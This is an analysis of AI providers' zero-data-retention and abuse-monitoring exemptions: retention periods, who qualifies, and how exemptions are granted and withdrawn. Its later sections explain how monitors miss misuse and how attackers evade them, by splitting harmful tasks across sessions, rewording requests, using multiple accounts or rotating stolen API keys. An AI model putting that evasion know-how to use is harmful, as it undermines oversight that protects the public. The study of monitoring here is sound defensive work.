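The law does not require providers to search for such images, but OpenAI chooses to scan image and file inputs on submission. In its August 2026 announcement, OpenAI cites the reporting law as its reason for keeping flagged images. That law covers only apparent abuse material, though, and a classifier will sometimes flag innocent images. OpenAI gives no time limit for keeping a flagged image that its human reviewers clear. A paediatric department that photographs rashes or injuries has more reason than most customers to ask how quickly OpenAI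 deletes images flagged by mistake.

AWS has a similar exception on Bedrock for images that customers send and images that models produce. AWS may refuse the request, and may store and review the flagged image only to decide whether it is abuse material.

Microsoft, Google Cloud and SpaceXSI don't list an image exception alongside their exemption terms, though the reporting duty also applies to them. SpaceXSI promises that under ZDR it never saves prompts or outputs to disk. If one of its checks identified an image covered by the reporting duty, the company would probably have to make an exception to that promise.

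### Classifier scores and user identifiers

Even when an exemption removes the text, the provider may keep the results of its automated checks. Anthropic is the most explicit about this, saying that under ZDR it still keeps safety classifier results to enforce its usage policy. For flagged chats, it gives no shorter retention period for exempt customers than its standard seven years.

OpenAI's terms also seem to let it keep classifier scores, though less clearly. OpenAI excludes "customer content" from the log and describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from that content, so on a literal reading the exclusion doesn't cover the scores. The procedure OpenAI describes for GPT-5 also requires it to keep some records, since it must count high-risk requests to cut off an organisation for repeating them and keep a user's safety identifier to block that user. OpenAI doesn't say whether any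 of this changes under ZDR. Customers concerned about this could ask whether the definition of customer content in their agreement includes classifier scores.

Microsoft would presumably need some record of earlier flags to recognise recurring abuse by an exempt customer, but it doesn't describe one. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* explains that on SageMaker, a separate service from Bedrock, AWS uses classifier metrics to spot recurring behaviour and does not store inputs or outputs. AWS doesn't describe an equivalent for Bedrock.

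A provider that kept scores and identifiers but not content could still do some monitoring. For instance, it could notice that one user of a chemistry application had triggered a weapons classifier 30 times in a week, and block that user. It couldn't reread the requests to check whether the classifier was wrong, and it would have no score to count for requests the classifier missed.

This leftover data can be sensitive too. A self-harm flag attached to a stable code for one patient is a kind of health record, even without any accompanying text. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests hashing email addresses, which hides them from a casual reader, but anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A random code that only the hospital can link to a person is safer. OpenAI currently can't unblock an individual identifier, so a false alarm about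 a doctor's requests could block that identifier permanently.

### Checking that the setting is on

Most providers apply exemptions to one part of an account at a time, so an approval letter doesn't prove that the exemption covers a particular request.

At OpenAI, an approved organisation can choose a different setting for each project, including "None", which switches the exemption off, so an administrator should check the setting for the project the software uses. Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organisation, so a company that opens a second organisation has to request ZDR again.

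Bedrock's settings apply to one region at a time. A company that chooses "none" in Virginia and later starts using Frankfurt gets each model's default policy in Frankfurt until someone changes it. A project's setting also overrides the account's. A company can prevent mistakes with an access policy that stops anyone from selecting a mode other than "none".

On Azure, the "ContentLogging" attribute appears with the value "false" once Microsoft has turned off log storage. If logging is on, the attribute doesn't appear. SpaceXSI's method is perhaps the most convenient, because every API response carries a header showing whether ZDR is active, and the customer's software can stop sending data if the value changes.

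These checks show how the provider has configured an account, but they don't let the customer see what is on the provider's disks, so contract terms and outside audits still matter.

### A patient file and an image

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's file and a photograph of a skin lesion to OpenAI's Responses endpoint and asks for a summary. It includes both in the request, uses no outside tools and leaves the "store" setting at its default. The table shows what content OpenAI could still hold, assuming the prompt cache is in use and no legal order or investigation extends the retention periods.

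| Setting | After one hour | After one day | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Abuse monitoring log, stored response, prompt cache | Abuse monitoring log, stored response | Possibly the stored response |
| Modified abuse monitoring | Stored response, prompt cache | Stored response | Possibly the stored response |
| ZDR | Prompt cache | Nothing | Nothing |

The stored response may repeat much of the patient's file. It can outlast the log because OpenAI keeps the log for at most 30 days but stored responses for at least 30. With modified abuse monitoring, the hospital can avoid storing the response by setting "store" to false, and after a day it is in the same position as under ZDR. But its developers have to do this in every request, whereas ZDR applies the setting automatically.

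Whichever row applies, OpenAI may also keep classifier scores for a period it doesn't specify, and it would keep the photograph if its scanner flagged it. A hospital that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe also needs approval for an "enhanced" version of either exemption before it can send images.

Suppose the doctors want to ask questions about the file for several months, so the developers put it in a vector store, a feature that isn't eligible for ZDR. OpenAI still keeps the content out of its abuse monitoring log, but the file stays in the vector store until someone deletes it. If someone deletes it on day 30, OpenAI takes another 30 days to remove it from its servers, for a total of 60 days. A hospital with ZDR would then have left more data with OpenAI than one that sent the original request under the default settings. It could avoid this by keeping the searchable index on its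 own systems and sending OpenAI only the relevant passages.

### The providers compared

The table covers ordinary exemptions and leaves out the special terms that some developers apply to their strongest models. For Google Cloud, it covers most of Google's own models for customers with a Master Agreement.

| Provider | Default log period | Human review under the exemption | Automated checks that continue | Main exceptions | How to confirm the setting |
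|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days on most endpoints | Only for images flagged as possible abuse material | Classifiers score each request separately | Ineligible endpoints; prompt cache for up to 24 hours; outside tools | Data Retention tab, for the organisation and each project |
| Microsoft (own Azure models) | Up to 30 days, according to a 2025 forum reply | None, unless the customer agrees to turn it back on | Real-time filter; automated review may continue | Saved conversations and files; preview features | "ContentLogging" shows "false" |
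| Anthropic (older models) | Deletion within 30 days | Not ruled out for flagged content | Safety classifiers, whose results Anthropic keeps | Flagged content for up to two years; Console; files, batches and code execution | Data retention period in the Console's privacy controls |
| AWS (Bedrock) | None for older Claude models; up to 30 days for flagged traffic to OpenAI's commercial models | Only for images flagged as possible abuse material | AWS may run automated abuse detection | Regions or projects with a different setting | Query the mode for each region and project, and the modes each model allows |
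| Google Cloud | Up to 90 days for suspicious prompts, on standard online terms | None by default | Safety classifiers | Durable cache; Search and Maps; Interactions API; Deep Research | Check the contract type and query each project's cache setting |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | 30 days | No stored content to review | Not specified | Any image the law requires it to report; SpaceXSI blocks features that need storage | Header on every API response |

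## Who qualifies for an exemption and how approval works

Some customers don't have to apply for an exemption, such as companies using older Claude models on Bedrock or most of Google's own models under a Master Agreement. Most others have to apply, and approval seems to depend mostly on whether they already have an account manager at the provider.

### How Microsoft's criteria loosened

Microsoft publishes more about its criteria than the other providers do, and older versions of its documents show how they have changed.

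In 2024, companies had to register before they could use OpenAI's models on Azure. Under Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, they had to attest to every use they planned, and Microsoft could ask them to verify this again later. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* described the customers who might want an exemption as those with sensitive, highly confidential or legally regulated data, and a use where harmful outputs or misuse were unlikely. Judging by Microsoft's change log, this version dates from between June 2023 and September 2024.

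A Microsoft moderator described the exemption in the same way on the company's support forum. In August 2024, Jeong had asked there about hospital records whose licence, as Jeong understood it, ruled out human review (Jeong, 2024, *How can I opt out of human review for my data*). The moderator replied that the opt-out was for "trusted customers with low-risk scenarios".

By 2025, Microsoft had dropped the low-risk condition from its description.

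| | 2024 | 2025 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensitive, highly confidential or legally regulated | Highly sensitive or highly confidential, or any data the customer doesn't want Microsoft to store and review |
| Likelihood of misuse | Low | Not mentioned |
| Who may apply | Managed customers and partners | The same, and more recently customers in an "eligible program" |
| Further limits | Restrictions on the use | Unspecified "additional requirements" |

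In 2024, a customer needed both sensitive data and a low-risk use to qualify for an exemption. A year later, the written criteria required only that the customer not want Microsoft to store and read its prompts. An advertising agency with no confidential data could meet the new criteria, and so could a company whose product attracts a lot of misuse.

These passages describe who might want an exemption, but Microsoft doesn't publish the criteria its reviewers use. Reviewers may still turn down a risky use. Microsoft also limits customers to the use they selected on the form, according to its FAQ on restricted services, which covers modified abuse monitoring.

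Microsoft gives no reason for the change. The AI review it introduced in November 2024, which doesn't need a stored log, may have made the condition seem less necessary.

Microsoft has since renewed some of its concern about risk, and now warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring. It doesn't name the models or say what the criteria are.

### The limit to managed customers

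Through all these revisions, Microsoft has required the applicant to be a managed customer or partner, meaning one that works directly with a Microsoft account team. Microsoft recently added an "eligible program" as an alternative, but doesn't say which programs count. An ordinary Azure customer can use most of the same models but can't get the exemption.

Small companies seem to have no clear way to meet this requirement. Microsoft's FAQ says it can't currently accept requests to become a managed customer, though other customers may fill in the form and wait to hear about joining a program. But when 坂井 (2025), in *Regarding the review status of the Azure OpenAI opt-out application*, asked about an application that had gone unanswered for more than ten business days, a moderator advised contacting the sales team and becoming a managed customer. A small clinic with a good reason for an exemption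 could submit the form, contact the sales team, and still not get one.

### Applying

The table covers only exemptions that need approval.

| Provider | Who may apply | Where | Published waiting time | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Managed customers and partners, or members of an eligible program | Online form | 5–10 business days, sometimes longer | One subscription |
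| OpenAI | "Eligible" customers, on unpublished criteria | Sales team | None | An organisation, which can then choose settings for each project |
| Anthropic | Unpublished | Sales or account team | None | One organisation |
| AWS, for models that require retention | Unpublished; the model's developer has a say | Account manager | None | One account and one model |
| Google Cloud, for other developers' "Advanced AI" models | Customers the developer approves | Account team | None | Approved projects |

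Microsoft rejects forms sent from personal email addresses. In *I would like guidance on the correct Microsoft channel for submitting feedback* (2026), a moderator told Cormack that approval to use Azure OpenAI covers a single subscription and that support tickets won't speed it up. The exemption also applies per subscription, so a team that opens a new subscription will start with default logging. A company with several Azure subscriptions should list them all before it applies.

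OpenAI asks customers to accept "additional requirements" but doesn't list them publicly. There is also little evidence of how long approval takes. A reply in *Data Privacy with OpenAI API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, notes that users have shared few examples of when OpenAI granted zero data retention or how long it took. In May 2026, the developer of a business platform complained on the same forum, in *Zero Data Retention (ZDR) request*, that OpenAI hadn't acknowledged the sales form after four business days. The developer couldn't tell whether the request had arrived, though four days is a short wait for an enterprise contract. Once OpenAI approves a customer, a Data Retention tab appears in the customer's settings.

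At Anthropic, the account team submits the request internally. If the request is for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on the enterprise plan, Anthropic confirms that the customer is eligible, turns on zero data retention (ZDR) and records the action in an audit log. Customers with web applications should test them before switching to ZDR, because Anthropic then rejects API calls that come directly from a browser, and the customer's servers have to make the calls instead.

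Eligible health organisations have a much quicker option. They can turn on Anthropic's setting for health data themselves by having an authorised legal representative accept the standard business associate agreement online. The controls take effect within about an hour. A hospital should probably try this before asking for ZDR, since organisations that already have ZDR can't use the self-service version.

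On Bedrock, AWS and the model's developer jointly decide on exemptions for models that require retention. Customers can confirm approval by checking that "none" appears in the list of modes the model allows for their account. After approval, AWS retains nothing from that account's use of the model, whichever mode the account has selected.

Google has made it harder for smaller customers to get an exemption for its own models. In 2025, Google didn't log prompts for customers it billed by invoice, even if they used its standard online terms, and anyone else could request an exception through a form. A version of the rules that covers Claude Fable 5 still included the form, so Google was offering it as late as June 2026. The current rules have no form for ordinary Google models and exempt only customers with a Master Agreement. A small firm on the online terms therefore has no published way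 to apply. It could ask Google for a Master Agreement, but Google may have little reason to negotiate one with a firm that spends a few hundred dollars a month.

### When location is the reason

A customer may also need an exemption to store its data in a particular country. For every storage region outside the United States, OpenAI requires a signed contract amendment and approval for one of its retention settings. In Europe, that setting can be one that may keep a log. The other eight regions, which include Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, require modified abuse monitoring or ZDR. Storing data in the United Arab Emirates requires a further approval.

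A Canadian furniture shop that wants its customer service chats stored in Canada must get approval for an exemption from OpenAI's 30-day abuse monitoring log, even if the chats contain no trade secrets and the shop doesn't object to the log. OpenAI doesn't explain this requirement. It may keep its ordinary logs in the United States, in which case logging the chats would break the promise to store them in Canada.

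An exemption doesn't show that OpenAI considered a customer's data especially sensitive or its use especially safe. Some customers may be exempt only because the default settings don't suit the country they are in.

### Losing an exemption

Microsoft's *For Online Services*, part of its standard terms, lets Microsoft limit a customer's access to an AI service if it has a "reasonable basis to believe" that the customer is breaking its rules, without having to prove a breach. Microsoft promises to suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary and normally to give notice. An exempt customer may be able to avoid further limits by agreeing to human review, so it would help to check in advance whether its own contracts allow that.

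OpenAI has two ways to withdraw an exemption for a particular model. It can move the customer to private retention without giving a reason. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can instead move the customer to Safety Retention, which allows human review of flagged content. OpenAI promises written notice but doesn't say how far in advance it will send it. A law firm would want the contract to specify a notice period long enough to move its work to another model.

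Anthropic doesn't publish a procedure for withdrawing ZDR from an individual customer. Its published exclusions mostly concern models and features.

A customer can also give up its exemption for part of its account. In Anthropic's Console, an administrator can turn on 30-day retention for one workspace to use a Covered Model there, while the other workspaces keep ZDR. The administrator accepts the new data retention terms by clicking through a dialog box, and the company's lawyers may never see them. Google requires similar consent for each project that uses Advanced AI models, and companies can restrict which employees can give it.

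### Responsibility for users

As a condition of both its exemptions, OpenAI makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires.

An exemption may not add much to a customer's contractual responsibility for its users. AWS and Microsoft make all customers responsible for their users, whether or not they are exempt. But without a log, OpenAI is much less likely to discover what a user did, and the customer may be the only one who can find out.

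The customer is also often better able to investigate possible misuse. If someone at a hospital asks about lethal doses, the hospital can find out that she works in toxicology, whereas OpenAI might have only a user code and a classifier score. But OpenAI doesn't publicly require exempt customers to keep logs, monitor users or report what they find, so a company could accept the responsibility and do nothing about it until something went wrong.

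Black Forest Labs, which develops image models, has stricter terms on Azure. They require customers to take "reasonable abuse monitoring measures" over their users' activity, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. The wording is vague, but a customer that did no monitoring would clearly be in breach.

A company that runs a public chat service may not realize that it could itself be an online service provider under the US law on reporting child sexual abuse material. AWS warns customers that they may have their own legal duties when AWS detects such images.

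### What the criteria test

Judging by what they publish, providers mostly assess a customer's commercial standing. Microsoft asks that customers have a Microsoft account team, and Google asks for a negotiated contract. OpenAI and Anthropic send applicants to their sales teams, which probably has a similar effect.

There is a reasonable case for this, because an account team knows which company it is dealing with and whom to call, and the company could lose its contract. Someone who signs up with a stolen credit card can disappear and start again. Commercial standing is therefore an easy way to check identity, but it is much less useful for predicting what a company's employees and users will do. It also excludes small organisations, whatever their reasons for wanting an exemption. If Jeong's project had no Microsoft account team, the licence on the hospital records would not have made it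 eligible.

The sensitivity of the data explains why a customer wants an exemption, but it is a poor guide to whether the customer will misuse the model, because someone planning misuse would also prefer that nobody read the prompts. None of these providers publicly asks for evidence that the customer has a duty to protect the data, such as a clause in a client's contract that forbids storage.

Providers now judge risk mostly by the model and much less by what the customer does with it. Microsoft's stricter criteria apply to advanced models, AWS decides model by model, and Google needs the developer's approval for the strongest models. This makes some sense, because a provider can test a model's capabilities but can't easily check what a customer says it will do. The drawback is that a hospital summarising letters faces the same rule as a company writing hacking tools.

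One of Anthropic's rules does depend on what the customer uses Claude for. Companies doing legitimate security work can apply to have some of Claude's cybersecurity blocks relaxed, but Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form says that organisations with ZDR aren't currently eligible. A customer can therefore have less monitoring or fewer blocks, but not both. That principle seems right to me, and it would work for other dangerous subjects.

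### Resellers

If a software company builds a contract-review tool on a provider's API and sells it to 300 law firms, the provider sees only one account. Granting that account zero data retention (ZDR) benefits all 300 firms, including any that the provider would have turned down if they had applied directly.

Microsoft's Azure terms forbid customers from reselling Azure itself, but a customer can give others access through its own product if it ensures that those users follow the rules. Microsoft also accepts exemption requests from managed partners. A firm with no account team may therefore be able to get the exemption indirectly by buying a partner's product.

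Resellers often need ZDR because their clients demand it. The developer who complained about OpenAI's silence in May 2026 had signed confidentiality agreements with clients, and those agreements required ZDR before any live traffic could go through the API. Refusing all such companies would be harsh, but approving them without asking about their clients would make it easy for those clients to avoid the provider's criteria.

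Approving clients one at a time is better. OpenAI's settings work by project, so a reseller could give each client that needs ZDR its own project and leave the others on default logging. The provider also needs a way to tell clients apart. Anthropic offers user profiles, which hold information about a reseller's customers but no prompts or outputs. Profiles fall outside ZDR, and Anthropic keeps them until the reseller deletes them. Some clients won't want the provider to know their names, so the reseller could use codes for them and agree to identify a client if there is a serious incident.

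Buying through a distributor is simpler. Carahsoft, a distributor that sells technology to US public bodies, has published a Google Master Agreement in which the customer and the reseller both complete the order form. Google's terms then bind the customer directly, and the customer presumably gets the default exemption itself.

### A checklist for approvers

This checklist is a proposal inferred from the gaps in the criteria above, and no provider publishes one like it. A reseller could use it for its own clients.

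1. **Verified identity.** Confirm that the company exists and that the applicant has authority to sign for it. A work email address isn't enough.
2. **Narrow use.** Get a written description of the task, the models and the features, along with the duty that makes the exemption necessary. Approve only the project that needs it.
3. **Known users.** The customer should be able to trace each request to a person, and should send the provider a stable code for that person. Anonymous public access is a reason to refuse.
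4. **Customer-side logs.** The customer should keep prompts and outputs on its own systems for at least 30 days and be able to search them after a warning. If it can't keep them that long, it should explain how it would investigate.
5. **A named security contact.** This person needs a monitored address and the authority to cut off a user the same day.
6. **Periodic renewal.** Review the approval every year, and sooner if the use, the model or the company's ownership changes.

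The third and fourth items matter most because they replace some of what the provider gives up. A clinic with 40 doctors and good records could pass all six even if it has never had an account manager. A large company with an anonymous public chatbot would fail the third, however much it spends. If that company mainly objects to outsiders reading the conversations, the provider could offer a setting that keeps an encrypted log but bars human review.

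An applicant can still lie about its use, and the approval process doesn't screen people who use stolen credentials. A provider that keeps classifier scores can at least compare them with the approved use at renewal. If a tool for summarising letters has set off a weapons classifier every week, the approver should ask why before renewing.

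## What misuse goes undetected when nothing is stored

A provider approves a customer once, but the customer's staff, users and security can all change afterwards. After approval, the provider relies on checking each request as it passes through and on any scores and account data it keeps. This catches openly harmful requests fairly well, but works much less well when someone spreads a task over many requests that each look ordinary.

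### What a classifier can do without memory

A real-time classifier that stores nothing can still assess a long conversation, because the customer's software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. When the user starts a new conversation, the classifier cannot connect it to the earlier one.

Such checks can work well within one conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that scores one conversation at a time. It caught essentially all attacks within a single conversation and wrongly flagged about 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real case in which a classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous.

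Other checks need information kept from earlier requests. Some need only scores and account data, which a provider may keep even under zero data retention (ZDR), but others need the text.

| Task | What scores and account data can show | What only stored content can show |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing repeated probing | Many blocked or high-scoring requests from one user | That the requests are variations on one prompt |
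| Linking a task split across sessions | At best, a run of slightly raised scores | What the parts add up to |
| Linking accounts | Shared payment cards, devices or networks | Shared wording, files or instructions |
| Spotting stolen credentials | Unfamiliar locations, hours or volumes | Work that doesn't fit the customer's business |
| Rechecking old traffic with a better classifier | Nothing | Misuse that the old classifier missed |
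| Investigating after a tip | Who used the model, when and how much | What they asked for and received |

The clearest loss is the ability to recheck past traffic. Anthropic recently launched classifiers for explosives and weapons development. It could run them over a month of stored traffic to find people who were already doing this work, but for a ZDR customer it can only check traffic from the launch date onward. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have served harmful purposes.

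### Twenty weak clues

Suppose one account in 100,000 is hostile, and each of its requests is a kind that an attacker is twice as likely to send as an ordinary user. Each such request doubles the odds that the account is hostile, so the first raises them from about 1 in 100,000 to about 2 in 100,000. If the provider blocked every account that sent one, it would block about 50,000 innocent users for each attacker, so it lets the request through. If it stores nothing, it can't combine that request with the next one, and the odds are again only about 2 in 100,000.

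A provider that stores requests can combine weak evidence from many of them. If 1 in 100,000 accounts is hostile, and a hostile account is twice as likely as a legitimate one to send each request, then after *n* independent requests the odds that the account is hostile are 2ⁿ to 99,999. The probability is about 1 in 100 after ten requests and passes one half after seventeen. After twenty, the odds are about 10 to 1, even though none of those requests would have justified a block by itself.

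This calculation needs only a running total for each user, so a provider that keeps scores under ZDR can do it without keeping any text. But it assumes the requests are independent, and real ones aren't. Someone with a security project asks twenty related questions because of the project, so after the first question the other nineteen are largely predictable. If the twenty provide only as much evidence as three independent requests, the odds are 8 in 100,000.

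A monitor that multiplies the evidence from each request, as if the requests were independent, will flag innocent people. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 accounts belong to security professionals whose requests look just like the attacker's. After twenty suspicious requests from one of these accounts, the monitor calculates odds of 10 to 1 that it belongs to the attacker. The true odds are 1 to 50, because there is one attacker and 50 professionals. A reviewer with only the scores has very little to go on. The text of the requests might show that the customer owns the system being tested, though an attacker can lie about that.

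The monitor also has to count harmless requests as evidence of innocence. A company that sends a million requests a month will send twenty unusual ones by chance. If the monitor counted only those, almost any large customer would look hostile.

Searching for coordinated groups of accounts has a similar problem, because innocent users coordinate too. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives the examples of a homework deadline, which sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts, which send templated prompts from several accounts. It proves that if an innocent group that behaves just like the attackers appears in a given week with probability π, any monitor with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the attackers with probability at most α/π. So if such a group appears in half of all weeks and the provider accepts a false alarm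 in 1% of weeks, it will catch at most 2% of attacks.

The study is about people who copy a model by querying it from many accounts, but its argument applies to other coordinated misuse. It also finds that attackers who pose as a rare type of user soon become too numerous to blend in, which is better news for providers. The study calculates from figures on real chatbot conversations that only about 14 of 100,000 accounts could hide this way over twelve weeks.

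### What cross-request monitoring catches in tests

Splitting a harmful task into parts helps attackers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on 50 dangerous multiple-choice biology questions. GPT-5 refused nearly all of them when asked directly, and only about 1% were answered correctly. When an attacking program broke the questions into harmless-looking parts, GPT-5 answered 48% of the parts, and the program got about half of the original questions right.

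Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, found the same pattern with nine models and two harmful tasks. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when spread over one conversation and 37% when each part went to a fresh session. Splitting the task didn't noticeably raise the success rate against some models, including GPT-5.4.

The monitor Magnet tracks what each user has obtained instead of guessing what they intend. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. After every session, a language model marks which components the user has obtained, and Magnet adds them to a checklist for that user. It raises an alarm when the checklist covers enough of any one attack. Repeated or harmless sessions add nothing to the checklist, so an attacker can't easily hide an attack among ordinary sessions.

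Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that works across accounts and tested it on simulated cyberattacks hidden in ordinary traffic. The monitor scores each request, groups it with similar ones from other users, and passes a group to a second language model when the group becomes suspicious enough. About 99% of requests skip this step, so most users notice no delay.

| Monitor | Test traffic | Attacks caught | False positives |
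|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone (Isak and Dressman) | 336 scenarios | 45% | 4% of alarms were wrong |
| One user's sessions together (Magnet) | Same | 75% | About 5% of alarms were wrong |
| Each conversation alone (Brown and colleagues) | 10 harmless conversations per harmful one | 75% | 2.7% of harmless conversations |
| Similar requests across accounts | Same | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations |
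| Each conversation alone | 100 harmless conversations per harmful one | 55% | 1.5% of harmless conversations |
| Similar requests across accounts | Same | 66% | 1.5% of harmless conversations |

The single-session rows show roughly what a provider can detect under ZDR if it keeps no scores. In these tests, monitors with memory caught between 6 and 30 more attacks in every 100 than monitors without it, which still caught about half of the attacks or more. Monitors with memory also caught attacks sooner, and they caught people who kept rewording attempts to get around the safeguards, even when those people switched accounts.

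The false positives matter more than they seem to. The larger test of the cross-account monitor included up to 27,200 harmless conversations, so a 1.5% false positive rate means up to about 400 were wrongly refused. Magnet's figures look better mainly because its test set was balanced. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless users. At that rate, monitoring 100,000 accounts with one attacker among them would produce about 3,600 false alarms and at most one correct alarm.

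A provider therefore can't cut off everyone that such a monitor flags. A person or a system has to review the flagged cases, usually by reading the requests. An exempt customer's requests get neither the initial flagging nor this review, unless the customer does it.

Attackers can evade both monitors. Magnet tracks one user ID, so an attacker can avoid it by opening several accounts, and it detects only attacks that experts have already broken down. Testers who spent two months attacking the cross-account monitor found that renaming files or changing their vocabulary could scatter related requests among different groups. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response, but they still expect a determined attacker to get some of the work done.

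Magnet's checklist contains no text, so a provider could in principle fill it in as a ZDR customer's requests pass through and then discard the requests. But if experts later added a component to the list, the provider couldn't check past requests to see who already had it. The customer might also object that a list of what its staff have produced is confidential.

### How providers found real campaigns

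Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024, was an early system for analysing many conversations at once. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model labels the groups, so that analysts can look at patterns without reading individual chats. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, even though none of their conversations broke the rules individually.

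Anthropic has since used Clio in threat investigations, along with classifiers and a method that summarises summaries. These tools reduce how much people have to read, but Clio still needs conversations to summarise. A summary made before the conversation is discarded might be enough for some purposes, though it would describe the customer's work and couldn't be redone later.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads for the company's investigations: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. The table shows what revealed some of the campaigns that providers reported in 2025 and 2026. The last column is a judgement about what would have happened if the accounts had been exempt.

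| Campaign | What revealed it | Effect of an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 targets using Claude Code | Stored content, linked across sessions | Anthropic would probably have missed most of it |
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside researchers | The tip would still have come, but would have been hard to confirm |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Same |
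| About 70 fake news sites | Anthropic's investigations in the region, with public signs such as near-identical articles posted within three minutes | The public signs would have remained, without the prompts |
| Virus research through a reseller's platform | Real-time classifier | The first alarm would have remained |
| Chinese software for targeting air defences | Internal investigation, using flagged content and account metadata | Anthropic would have had much less to work with |
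| Rival labs copying Claude's abilities | Metadata, irregular activity and special classifiers | Much of this would have remained |
| Malware that used OpenAI's service to pass on commands | Microsoft's investigation of a break-in | None |

In the last case, Microsoft's incident responders found malware they called SesameOp on a victim's systems in July 2025. They worked with OpenAI, which disabled the account involved. A classifier for harmful prompts would have been little use, because the account had barely used a model.

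Most cases are harder to classify. Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, two began with outside tips. Anthropic credits the other seven to its own detections or investigations, usually without saying whether the first lead came from content or metadata. OpenAI is even vaguer. It had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025 and said it looked at patterns of behaviour more than single exchanges, but BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* noted that OpenAI doesn't explain in detail how it flags abuse.

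Some of Anthropic's cases show misuse that can't be detected from a single request. One app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps advertised as fully human, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Each chat on its own looked like ordinary role-play. In another case, Claude refused nine of an Iranian user's ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the user split the work into small tasks across later sessions.

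Even a full log shows only what happened at one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, and the operators of the virus-research platform sent a competitor requests that Claude would refuse. A tip from another provider may be the only way to connect the activity at the two companies.

### Stolen keys

An API key is a password that a company's software uses to reach a model. Someone who steals one can use the model at the company's expense and under its name. If the company has zero data retention (ZDR), the provider doesn't store the thief's prompts or outputs either.

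Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several groups that used stolen API keys. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so the traffic blended in with the owners'. All the keys came from customers' systems, and many thieves find keys in public code or mobile apps. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the owners had zero data retention.

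A provider can often spot a stolen key without reading prompts. If a German manufacturer's key starts being used at night from a rented server in another country, that is suspicious whatever the prompts contain. The activist's method was designed to defeat this kind of check. When the check fails, the content becomes much more useful, because a manufacturer has no obvious reason to scan a political party's website.

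The customer may be better placed than the provider to notice misuse of a key. The customer knows which of its programs should be using each key and can limit where a key works.

Microsoft had a similar case on Azure. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, it accused a group of stealing keys from Azure OpenAI customers, including US companies, and selling access to people who made harmful images. Microsoft had discovered the stolen keys in use in July 2024. It has not said publicly how much it learned from the images and how much from account data. Some later evidence came from neither source. After a court let Microsoft seize a website the group used, several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another.

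### Acting without reading the content

A provider can investigate suspected misuse using its business records, as Microsoft did in 2025. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft reviewed its own financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, without looking at the unit's data. These records supported parts of the reporting, including details about storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. In September, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's storage and AI subscriptions.

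So Microsoft could confirm enough to act without opening any files, but only after journalists told it what to look for. An earlier review, in May, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. That was a somewhat different question, and Microsoft said at the time that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own systems.

This case was mostly about cloud storage, where a large surveillance archive shows up on the bill. Misuse of a language model can be much smaller. One customer of a reseller spent about an hour using Claude to draft an entire grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, and nobody would notice an hour's use on an invoice. Login records connected the reseller to a group of banned accounts, but they couldn't show what that customer had written.

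Press reports and tips are also least likely to reveal misuse at the customers that most want an exemption. Outsiders can see a fake news site, but not what a bank's employee asks an internal assistant.

### Are vetted companies ever the attackers?

The main argument for ZDR's safety is that banks and hospitals rarely attack anyone. Most of the people in Anthropic's report used fake accounts, resellers or stolen keys, and it would be unusual for a large company to openly misuse its own account.

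The arithmetic partly supports this view. If vetting reduces the share of hostile accounts from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million, the odds that the twenty suspicious requests came from a hostile account fall from 10:1 to about 1:10. Monitoring vetted customers across requests would then produce mostly false alarms, each exposing an innocent company's confidential material to a reviewer.

But this counts accounts, and thousands of people the provider never vetted can use a single company's account. Thieves may also outnumber hostile customers. If one vetted customer in 10,000 had a key stolen each year, that would be a thousand times the share of hostile customers in the example. Nobody has published the real rate, but Anthropic's cases make it hard to assume it is close to zero.

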